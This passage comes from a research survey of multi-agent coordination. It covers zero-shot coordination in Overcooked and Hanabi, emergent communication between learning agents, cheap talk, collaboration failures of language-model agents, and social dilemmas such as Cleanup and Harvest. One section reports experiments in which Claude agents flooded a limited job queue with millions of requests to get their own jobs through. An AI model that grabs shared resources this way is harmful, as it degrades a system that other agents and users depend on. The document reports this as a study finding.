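In two of the kitchens, unfamiliar partners had never been a problem. In the other three, most of the improvement came from preparing agents for unfamiliar situations. An agent might freeze because its partner had put a plate on a counter where the agent had never seen one, even though their plans were compatible.

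Gessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number always reveals the animal by being odd or even, so Bob can guess correctly every time without an agreement with Alice. But a Bob trained with only one Alice has seen only the bulbs she lights, and he fails with a different Alice. When the researchers trained Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he scored perfectly with everyone.

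Unfamiliar situations don't explain every failure to coordinate. In Coordination Ring, self-play scores also rose after the extra training, to 269, leaving a 71-point gap between self-play and cross-play. Gessler and colleagues think this kitchen has two equally good strategies, so some failures there may occur because the partners learned different conventions.

### Training with varied partners

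If agents fail because they have trained with only one partner, an obvious remedy is to train them with many. Strouse and colleagues (2021) did this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained a group of agents by self-play and saved copies of each at several points during its training. The finished agents play well in somewhat different ways, while the early copies play clumsily, as a human beginner might. They then trained a new agent to play as well as possible with all of these agents and copies. When paired with people in Overcooked, the new agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, and higher than agents trained with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner.

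The method wouldn't solve the lever game. Every partner in the group would have learned to pull one of the nine 1.0 levers, so the new agent would never have a reason to pull the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues had tried training with a population of agents in Hanabi, but it did not produce high cross-play scores. Varied partners are more useful in a game like Overcooked, where one cook can watch the other and respond.

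Training partners may also vary in the wrong ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen in which tomato soup takes more steps than onion soup. All the skilled partners in the training group make onion soup because it earns more. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it. In *Bidirectional Distillation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that training against past versions of a group's policies prepares an agent only for partners who resemble them. They propose pushing some training partners away from anything the group has done before.

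### Training in varied kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen during training instead of the partner. They wrote a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens and trained an agent across them by self-play. They then tested several methods in 100 new kitchens with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained in only one kitchen, including the Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored zero in all 100, even though the rules and the recipe were the same. Jha and colleagues think that these agents memorise sequences of movements, such as going to the third square from the left, and never learn that the job is to cook onions and deliver them.

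Training in many kitchens can prepare an agent for new partners because a memorised routine is useless when the layout keeps changing. The agent has to learn habits that work almost anywhere, such as keeping out of the other cook's way. In a study with 80 people, agents trained in varied kitchens had the fewest collisions with their human partners. They scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents but lower than agents trained with E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the training partner's behaviour and teaches the agent to predict what the partner will do. But people rated the varied-kitchen agents as better partners than the E3T agents. The E3T agents also had an advantage on score, because they had trained in the two kitchens used in the study, which the varied-kitchen agents had never seen.

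Training in varied environments does not always prevent agents from forming private conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game in which two agents must go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts did well in new layouts with their usual partners, but worse with new partners. When both the partner and the layout were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners in varied layouts.

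The combined method also did best in Overcooked. In a study with 73 people, Zhang and colleagues' agent scored higher than the five others tested, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. E3T was not among the five, so it is unclear which method works best with people in a familiar kitchen. The evidence for varied training is much stronger in unfamiliar kitchens, where agents trained in a single kitchen could hardly play at all.

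### When copies need to act differently

Some common-interest games require players to make different choices. Two people searching for a lost dog should take different paths, and two agents working on the same list of tasks should start with different items. Identical agents are badly suited to these games, though they are well suited to games like meeting in New York, where their choices must match. If both copies receive the same information and always choose the option that looks best, they will make the same choice.

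Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several cases of Claude agents making the same or similar choices in experiments. Thirty agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and eighteen chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their own line of work on the code. In a writing workshop where agents could write about anything, several in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, a program for drawing realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents duplicated projects even though they could communicate with one another.

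"mvp-game-loop" would have been an excellent focal point if the thirty agents had been trying to pick the same name, but they needed different names, and a random draw would have worked much better. If each agent had picked at random from a list of 1,000 names, each would have had a 97% chance of getting a name that nobody else picked. Engineers have long used this solution in computer networks, where two machines that transmit at the same time each wait for a random interval before trying again. The agents could have done this without agreeing on anything, but they needed to recognise that others were facing the same choice and would probably reason in the same way.

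The most extreme case involved a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. This was only partly a failure of coordination, because an agent that checks more often may get ahead of the others, so each had some reason to flood the queue even though all of them suffered. The agents' similarity made the problem worse, since the queue might have handled the load if only one agent in ten had thought of doing this.

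Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different instructions and histories and come from different companies. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. The examples come from a handful of experiments, and for most of them Anthropic doesn't report how often the problem occurred. One remedy it suggests is a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, although the duplicated projects show that being able to communicate isn't enough.

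### Is a little practice enough?

Zero-shot coordination may be the wrong goal. People who work together usually have time to get used to each other, and an agent that learned its partner's habits within a few minutes would be useful even if it started badly. As early as 2019, *The Hanabi Challenge* recommended letting an agent watch ten games between its future teammates before playing with them. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that zero-shot tests may be unrealistic and recommend studying agents that adapt over a few games.

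Suppose two strangers play the lever game repeatedly, choosing at random among the nine 1.0 levers until they match, then staying with that lever. On average they earn nothing for eight rounds and 1.0 in every round after that. A pair that always pulls the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 per round, so the experimenting pair has earned more in total only after about 80 rounds. The 0.9 lever is much better for a single meeting but slightly worse for a long partnership.

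The strangers could find a match sooner if one kept pulling the same lever while the other tried each of the nine in turn. They would waste only four rounds on average and would be ahead after about 40. But they would have to know which of them should stay put, because if both stay on different levers, they never match. So adapting to each other also requires some coordination, and two agents with incompatible ways of adapting may do no better than two with incompatible conventions.

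Current training methods do not reliably produce this ability. Gessler and colleagues built kitchens in which only one cook can see which soup to make, and both learn whether each delivery was correct. No code learned in advance will work with every partner, but the cooks could work out a signal as they go. The cook who can see the order puts an object on a counter, the other guesses which soup it means, and they keep that meaning if the delivery is correct. In the simpler of these kitchens, self-play agents averaged 145 points with themselves and −81 with unfamiliar partners, mostly because they kept delivering the wrong soup. With unfamiliar partners, Other-Play agents averaged −3 and Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 6.

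In practice, a fixed policy can still adapt if it has a memory, because it can respond to what its partner did a minute ago without further training. The best Overcooked agents adjust to people within a single game this way. Carroll and colleagues thought in 2019 that adjusting to the human player explained the gains from training with a human model. So the objection is persuasive when partners will work together for a long time and early mistakes do little harm. It is much weaker for two cars that meet once at a junction, or for a Hanabi team that loses its last life before anyone has worked out what the hints mean.

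## Learning to communicate

When one Overcooked cook puts an object on the counter to tell the other which soup to make, the two are playing a signalling game. David Lewis described such games in *Convention*. A speaker sees a fact the listener can't see and sends a message, and the listener then chooses an action. Both players' payoffs depend on the fact and the action, but not on the message. The message has no meaning at the start.

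Suppose treasure is hidden in either a north cave or a south cave. The speaker knows which and can send the listener one of two signals, A or B. Both players earn 1 if the listener goes to the correct cave. If A means north and B means south, the listener finds the treasure every time. The opposite code works equally well, so the players have to settle on a convention, just as the walkers in the corridor do.

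But there is also an equilibrium in which they don't communicate. The speaker sends A or B at random, and the listener ignores the message. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because the listener would ignore a truthful message and can learn nothing from a random one. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It exists even though the players want the same thing and have no reason to lie.

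### How two learners get stuck

Suppose the treasure is in the north cave 70% of the time, and two independent learners start by acting at random. The listener soon learns to go north whatever it hears, which earns an average reward of 0.7.

The speaker now tries out its messages. The listener goes north after both A and B, so both messages bring the same reward and training gives the speaker no reason to prefer either. The listener occasionally tries going south after B. Since the speaker sends B at random, going south brings an average reward of 0.3 instead of 0.7, and the listener learns even more firmly to ignore messages.

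A little luck doesn't free them. Suppose the speaker drifts towards a code and sends A for north and B for south 60% of the time. After hearing B, the listener should think that the treasure is in the south cave with probability

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.39

Going north is still the better choice. The listener benefits from following the speaker's messages only once the speaker uses the code correctly more than 70% of the time, and until then the speaker gets no reward for improving. If the caves were equally likely, even a slight tendency to use a code would help the listener, and the babbling equilibrium would be unstable.

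Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, described this trap and noted that a common training technique makes it worse. Researchers often give agents a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour so that they keep exploring. When the bonus applies to messages, it pushes the speaker back towards sending random ones.

One solution is to train the two agents almost as a single network, using the listener's errors to correct the speaker's messages directly. This generally works better, but each agent then needs access to the other's internal workings. Eccles and colleagues wanted a method for agents that learn separately.

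### Rewarding agents for speaking and listening

Their method adds one extra term to the speaker's training and another to the listener's. Both terms are losses, quantities that training tries to reduce. The speaker's is

signalling loss = −λ H(π̄) + (H(π(·|x)) − H_target)²

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. It is zero if an agent always does the same thing and highest if all its options are equally likely. The history *x* is everything the speaker has observed so far, π(·|x) gives the probability of each message after that history, and π̄ averages these probabilities over all histories. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts.

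The first term rewards the speaker for using all its messages about equally often overall. The second rewards it for being fairly predictable in any particular situation. To do both, it has to send different messages in different situations.

Eccles and colleagues found that training the speaker to be completely predictable in each situation led to poor solutions. To switch gradually from always sending A in some situation to always sending B, a speaker must pass through a stage where it sends each half the time, which the loss would penalise. They therefore set the target entropy for each situation at about half the maximum. With 20 messages, this is roughly as unpredictable as choosing evenly among four or five of them.

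The listener's loss is

listening loss = −Σₐ |π(a|x) − π₀(a|x′)|

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the listener takes action *a* given its history *x*, and *x′* is that history without the messages. The term π₀ is an estimate of what the listener would do without the messages. Eccles and colleagues compute it by running the listener's own network with zeros in place of the messages and training the result to match the listener's usual behaviour. The more the messages change the listener's behaviour, the lower the loss.

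Neither loss favours a useful code over a useless one. A speaker can reduce its loss by reporting irrelevant details, and most ways a listener can react to a message do harm. The losses are meant to get one agent to start using messages, so that the ordinary reward gives the other a reason to respond.

Eccles and colleagues first tested this on an addition task. The speaker and the listener each see a different handwritten digit, the speaker sends one of 20 messages, and the listener has to name the total. Both get a reward of 1 if the answer is right. In the second test, Treasure Hunt, two agents move through a set of tunnels for 500 steps. One agent can see treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but can't reach it. Its partner can reach the treasure but, without help, has to search four tunnels one by one. Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents in each condition.

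| Extra losses | Digit sum: pairs that learned to communicate | Treasure Hunt: pairs that learned to communicate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Without the extra losses, pairs in the digit game earned 0.1, which the listener can get by guessing. With the signalling loss, successful pairs earned 0.99.

Eccles and colleagues also tested their explanation by calculating, at intervals during training, how much a perfect listener could gain from the current speaker's messages and how much a perfect speaker could gain from the current listener. Without the extra losses, both figures stayed low. As their explanation predicts, the listener's potential gain rose first when they added the signalling loss, and the speaker's rose first when they added the listening loss.

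The digit game also shows that learners can get stuck under milder conditions than in the cave example. If the listener sees a 4, the total is between 4 and 13, with all ten totals about equally likely. Even a slightly informative message should help the listener a little, but in 50 runs the gain was never large enough for the agents to learn from.

In Treasure Hunt, it was easier to get agents to communicate than to get them to communicate well. Most pairs that learned to communicate used a very limited code. In a typical pair, the agent that could see the treasure stayed by the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there. When it wasn't, its partner still had to search the other three tunnels. Adding both extra losses raised the average reward only from 12.5 to 15.1.

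Agents still need the ordinary reward to choose what to say. In *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, Villanger and Bojesen (2023) used a game like Mastermind, in which one agent guides the other towards a hidden sequence. Separately trained agents using discrete symbols scored 0.69 when the speaker learned from the reward alone, 0.55 when it learned from the signalling loss alone, and 0.78 when it learned from both, on a scale where perfect play averages 1.

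### Messages that change nothing

Agents can also appear to communicate when they don't. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents to play small payoff-table games like those in the first section, with a new random table each round. Before acting, each agent could send the other a message. The researchers then used a popular measure called speaker consistency:

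speaker consistency = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

Here *m* is an agent's message and *a* is the same agent's next action. The measure is zero if the two are unrelated and rises as the message reveals more about the action. In games with two options per player, the measure was 0.20, far above the level for random messages. One agent seemed to be announcing its next move clearly.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents, but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent received it. Speaker consistency was still 0.20, so a benefit to the agents could not explain why the pattern developed.

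The agents' messages correlated with their actions because of how the agents were designed. Each used one network for both its action and its message, with separate outputs only at the end. The network learned to group situations by the action they called for, and the message output reflected this grouping by accident. Speaker consistency, which measures how closely messages track actions, was nearly as high when the researchers did not train the message output at all, and it fell to 0.03 when they gave each agent separate networks for acting and speaking.

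To detect real communication, a researcher has to change the message and see whether the listener acts differently. Lowe and colleagues called their measure of this the causal influence of communication. In each game, they replaced the message with every possible alternative and recalculated the probabilities of the listener's actions. Doing this game by game matters because averaging across games can hide the message's influence. If the best response to "I'll play the top row" is to go left under half the payoff tables and right under the others, the message will look unrelated to the listener's action on average, even if the listener always follows it.

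In the smallest games, average causal influence was 1.408, on a scale where 1.386 means no influence. Influence was within 2% of that minimum in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The messages were useless partly because each agent could already see both agents' payoffs and use them to predict the other's moves.

Switching off the channel after training is a less reliable test of whether an agent uses the messages, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the original input contained nothing useful. Eccles and colleagues used a better test in Treasure Hunt. They replaced the messages with a constant signal that normally meant a particular tunnel. In the typical pair, the searching agent then reached that tunnel in about 36 steps instead of 101, so it was evidently acting on the messages.

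### The codes that agents invent

Some pairs of agents learn to communicate without extra losses. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained agents on a question-and-answer game with 64 objects that vary in colour, shape and style, with four options for each. The answerer sees an object, and the questioner has two rounds to find out, for example, its colour and shape. The agents reached near-perfect training scores in every version of the game.

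The agents' codes did not resemble a language. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols. Objects that the agents had not seen in training had no assigned symbols, and the agents succeeded on only 25.6% of them. A code with separate symbols for "red" and "square" would have worked for any red square, including one they had not seen.

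Reducing the vocabulary to twelve symbols, one for each colour, shape and style, did not solve this. The answerer still used the same symbol to mean different things in different rounds. Symbols acquired stable meanings only after Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary to four and erased its memory between rounds.

The codes that agents invent can be inefficient too. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) found that agents used their longest messages for the most common inputs, whereas human languages tend to have shorter words for common things. People save effort by being brief, but these agents were not penalized for longer messages.

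Codes like these are hard for outsiders to use. A newcomer can't work out what a catalogue number means from its parts, just as the Hanabi agents from different training runs could not interpret one another's hints.

### When interests conflict

The speakers so far could gain only by being understood. If the speaker's and listener's interests differ, the listener also has to consider whether the speaker is telling the truth. Cheap talk gives little help with this because, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out, it is free, non-binding and unverifiable.

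Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey information, but only roughly. Suppose a department needs some amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. The finance office wants to grant exactly that amount, but the department wants 10 more.

Exact requests can't work, because a department that needed 50 would ask for 60 if the office believed it. A vaguer code can work. The department says "small" if it needs less than 30 and "large" if it needs more, and the office grants the average need in each range, which is 15 or 65. A department that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 away from either grant, so it has no preference between them. One that needs less prefers 15 and one that needs more prefers 65, so no department gains by lying.

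If the department wants *b* more than it needs, the boundary between "small" and "large" is at 50 − 2*b*. The players can use up to seven categories when *b* is 1, but only two when *b* is 10. Once *b* reaches 25, the "small" range disappears and babbling is the only equilibrium.

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested how learning agents behave when their interests partly conflict. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each knows how much it values each item but not how much the other does. They take turns proposing divisions until one accepts the other's latest proposal, and they earn nothing if time runs out. Selfish agents maximised their own reward, while prosocial agents maximised the pair's combined reward.

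The researchers also varied what the agents could tell each other. In some versions, an agent could see its partner's proposals, which were binding if accepted. In others, the proposals stayed hidden and the agents could exchange only strings of meaningless symbols. The table gives the total reward as a share of the maximum.

| | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
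| Selfish agents | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial agents | 95% | 99% | 92% |

Symbols did not help the selfish agents. They mostly repeated a single symbol, and which of them took everything was random. When they could see each other's proposals, they made concessions and divided the items fairly evenly. The prosocial agents scored well even without communicating, because one of them could take everything it valued. With symbols, they came close to the best possible division without any extra training losses.

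Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language can emerge only where there is cooperation. The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, and Crawford and Sobel's result allows for partial honesty when interests are close. Cao and colleagues also pointed out that their agents had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't punish one another for past lies. They suspected that cheap talk would become more reliable if the same agents played repeatedly. However, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* cites a similar failure among selfish agents in social dilemmas.

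Extra losses may not be the right remedy here. Eccles and colleagues tested their losses only on agents with a shared reward, and warned that an agent trained to reveal what it knows, or to react to whatever it hears, becomes easier to exploit.

### What a shared language does not solve

Language-model agents start with a rich common code, so they have no need to invent one. To find out what they still lose by having to talk, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave pairs of agents 32 kinds of puzzle that most models can solve alone. They split each puzzle into two halves, neither of which is enough to solve it, and gave one half to each agent. The two agents were copies of the same model and could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds. The researchers defined the loss as

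collaboration tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of two agents with half each

This is the coordinator baseline expressed as a difference. The paper also reports the tax as a percentage of the lone agent's score. Across eleven models, pairs lost an average of 28%. They lost 44% on spatial puzzles such as mazes, 24% on questions about relationships such as family trees, and 15% on constraint puzzles such as scheduling.

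Splitting a puzzle also makes it harder to read, because the two halves may not fit together neatly. Sun and colleagues therefore gave a single agent both halves in the same form the pairs received.

| Puzzle type | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, two halves | Two agents, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relational | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraints | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

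A lone agent lost very little when it had to combine the halves. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to combine them through conversation.

More capable models lost less. The weakest lost roughly half of what they could achieve alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and apparently 0.932 when paired with a copy, a loss of about 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.945 alone and apparently 0.869 when paired, a loss of about 8%. Both percentages are rough because the paper describes the paired scores inconsistently. On the constraint puzzles, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, so newer models may lose less on puzzles this easy.

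### Where conversations fail

Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations and sorted the descriptions into four stages of a conversation at which agents go wrong:

- Grounding: an agent states something that neither half of the puzzle supports. In a street-map puzzle, one agent swapped rows and columns and reported walls that did not exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls.
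- Querying: neither agent asks for a fact that it needs. In a logic puzzle, two agents took turns announcing clues for seven messages and never asked each other anything. They got one of twelve answers right.
- Integration: the agents propose an answer without first combining what they know. One pair agreed on the first step through a maze and then ended the conversation.
- Re-derivation: an agent accepts an answer without checking it. In another maze, an agent drew a combined map with a wall on it, proposed a route through the wall, and ended the conversation in the same message.

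Two thirds of the failed conversations had problems at two or more stages, while 13% had problems at none of the four. An automated judge assigned these labels. It agreed fairly well with four human experts on a sample of 100 conversations, though less well on whether an agent had checked the answer.

Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the agents' prompts. Agents had to give a source for every factual claim, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and redo the reasoning before finishing. Together, the instructions closed 38% of the gap between pairs and lone agents, with a margin of error of 14 points. Each message was longer, but the average number of turns fell from 18 to 16, so the improvement did not come from extra turns.

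The instruction to redo the reasoning seems to have mattered most. Without it, the other three instructions closed only about 10% of the gap. The size of the overall improvement is uncertain because the paper gives the average gain as 0.079 in one place, but an appendix reports a rise from 0.402 to 0.439, about half as much. The paper does not identify the models that received the instructions, and 0.402 is well below the eleven-model average of about 0.62. The strongest models, which have much less to recover, may gain less.

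*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that checking for mistakes matters more than avoiding them. It compares 500 successful debates with 3,211 that ended with a wrong answer. In each debate, several open-weight models answered a question, read one another's answers and tried again. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. The paper also reports failures to correct errors in 94.9% of the failed debates, but this figure is less informative because any debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct something.

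Groups of seven agents failed about as often as groups of three. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but were more likely to override a member who had the right answer.

### Sharing facts and judging sources

A group can also go wrong when nobody makes a mistake, because the decisive facts are split among its members. Anthropic tested this with what psychologists call a hidden-profile task. Groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four know favour the worse candidate. Each agent also knows something that the others don't, and these private facts together show that the other candidate is better.

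Groups of agents running Mythos 5, the best of the Claude models tested, reached a majority for the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36% of trials, so most models did worse after discussion than the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so lack of ability does not explain these failures. Human groups have the same weakness. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and members either keep their private facts to themselves or give way once the others agree.

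To do well in one of Anthropic's tests, an agent has to believe a colleague who contradicts everyone else. The other test penalises agents for being too trusting. A listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts, one of whom lies at a fixed rate. The researchers don't warn the listener about this, but the scouts' reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict what honest scouts say. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

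A company ran these tests on its own models, and the scouts followed a script, so they could not adapt their lies to the listener as a real opponent might. Still, the two tests together show why simply telling an agent to be more trusting, or more sceptical, would not be enough. An agent that readily believes a lone dissenter will do better in the hidden-profile task but worse if the dissenter is the lying scout.

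## Social dilemmas among self-interested learners

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium when two players play the prisoner's dilemma once. When the same players meet repeatedly, each has to consider how their choice now affects the other's behaviour later, and this can make cooperation worthwhile even for a player who cares only about their own payoff.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists knew this result for years before anyone published a proof, so they called it the folk theorem. It concerns players who play the same game over and over. Take any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself if everyone else tried to hurt it. The theorem states that some equilibrium of the repeated game has those payoffs, under these conditions:

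- The players can see what the others did in earlier rounds.
- They do not know of a last round. If they did, they could reason backwards from it, as in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma.
- They care enough about the future.

Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a general version of the folk theorem in 1986. For three or more players, their proof also requires, roughly, that the group can punish one player without hurting all the others in the same way.

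The discount factor, δ, measures how much players care about the future. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. A player facing this partner can compare two totals:

continue to cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

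defect now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

The first total is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Compared with cooperating throughout, a defector gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round. If δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, but if δ is 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection 5.4. The threat of permanent defection is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by being the only one to stop.

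Permanent defection from the first round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because cooperating with a partner who always defects loses a player a point per round and brings nothing later. There are many equilibria in between. For example, one player might cooperate in every round while the other cooperates only in every second round, which gives them averages of 1.5 and 4. Both do better than the 1 they would get from permanent defection, so if they are patient enough, the threat of permanent defection can sustain even this unequal arrangement. The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict whether players will cooperate or defect.

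Independent learners have a further difficulty, because neither retaliates at the start of training. If two learners begin by choosing at random, each cooperates half the time whatever the other did in the previous round, so cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. Both are likely to learn to defect before either learns to punish defection. Researchers working on opponent shaping try to avoid this by training agents to consider how their behaviour changes what the other agent learns.

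### Cooperation as a course of action

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by making a single move, but a fishing crew that wants to preserve a fishery has to limit its catch for months, and it can do so to varying degrees. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that in such situations "cooperative" should describe policies rather than individual actions.

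To check whether a game is a sequential social dilemma, researchers choose one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting. They let the policies play each other and enter the long-run rewards in a two-by-two table, as if the players had chosen their policies in a single move. Mutual cooperation has to be better than mutual defection, better than being exploited, and better than an equal chance of exploiting or being exploited. Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator yields a higher reward than cooperating with it, or fear, when mutual defection is better than being exploited. In the stag hunt the reason is fear, in Chicken it is greed, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is both.

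Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners in a game called Gathering. The players collect apples, which grow back after a while, and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player for some time. Firing earns no reward, but removing the rival leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if removed players stayed out for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful.

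In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both get a reward if they are near the prey when one of them catches it. The wolves hunted together more when the shared reward was larger. Both games had the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma, but Leibo and colleagues found that the same change to the set-up made cooperation more likely in one game and less likely in the other. What learners do therefore depends on how hard each policy is to learn as well as on the payoff table.

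### Cleanup and Harvest

Two larger games have become the standard tests. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used them with groups of five in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Players earn one point per apple in both games.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if the water supply is clean. Waste builds up in the water, and somebody has to leave the field to remove it. Each player would rather pick apples while others clean, but if nobody cleans, no apples grow.

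In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and if the players pick a patch bare, it never recovers. A player who takes the last apple gets the full reward for it, while everyone shares the loss of future apples. In both games, the selfish choice is rewarded immediately and the damage comes later. Players can also fine one another with a beam.

With five players, a payoff table would need five dimensions, so researchers draw a Schelling diagram instead. It has one line for a cooperator's reward and another for a defector's, both plotted against the number of other players who cooperate. Wherever the defector's line is higher, a player gains by defecting.

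Ordinary independent learners failed to find good outcomes in either game. Hughes and colleagues saw two obstacles. The players have to change their behaviour together, because one player's restraint achieves little. They also have to learn that picking an apple now can leave a patch bare hundreds of steps later, which is difficult when the reward for picking is immediate.

However, self-interested learners do sometimes cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained a single agent in a version of Harvest and then added players one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the orchard productive in all five training runs, but the orchard collapsed with five to seven players. A lone player bears the whole loss from overpicking, while a group shares it, so each of seven players bears only about a seventh.

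Cleanup can be harder because one cleaner may not be enough. In the version included in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine games, apples grow only if at least three players clean, so a learner that cleans alone loses time and gets no apples. Self-interested agents earned an average of zero in this version.

### Changing what agents want

Many people dislike unequal outcomes, and economists have used this to explain why people cooperate in laboratory games. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents the same dislike. If there are *N* players and player *i* earns rᵢ, it learns from

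Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all the other players *j*. The α term reduces a player's reward when others are ahead, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term reduces it when the player itself is ahead, which they compare to guilt. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave the strongest results, a player with 10 apples loses 0.4 when the other four have 2 each, and each of those four loses 10. Since players rarely earn apples at the same moment, the agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

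Guilt worked best in Cleanup. A player who picks apples while others clean gets ahead and receives the penalty immediately, so it does not have to learn about distant consequences. But many players needed the guilt term for this to work. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but it worked much better than guilt in Harvest, even when only one player in five was envious. Envious players promptly fined those who overpicked.

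A simpler method is to share rewards. Willis and colleagues let each agent keep a proportion *s* of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

reward after sharing = s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the others

Suppose five people each have $1 and can put it in a fund that triples the money and divides it equally. Each dollar contributed returns 60 cents to every player, including the contributor, so a selfish player keeps the dollar. Now suppose each player keeps a fraction *s* of its rewards and splits the rest equally among the others. A contributor then gives up only *s* dollars, because the rest of the dollar would have gone to the others anyway. It still gains 60 cents, partly from what it keeps of its own return and partly from what the others pass on, so contributing pays whenever *s* is below 0.6. Willis and colleagues call this threshold the game's self-interest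 level and use it to measure how severe a dilemma is. A dilemma is mild if players can keep almost all of their rewards and still want to cooperate.

Guo and colleagues tested different amounts of reward sharing. In the table, a weight of 0.5 means that an agent values a point for another player half as much as a point for itself. With a weight of 1, all agents learn from the same reward.

| Game | Weight 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
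|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1260 | 1780 | 1310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, players can dig iron alone or more valuable gold together, and a little sharing is enough. In Gift Refinement, a token becomes more valuable when a player gives it away, so players do well only if others give in return, and any reduction in sharing hurts them.

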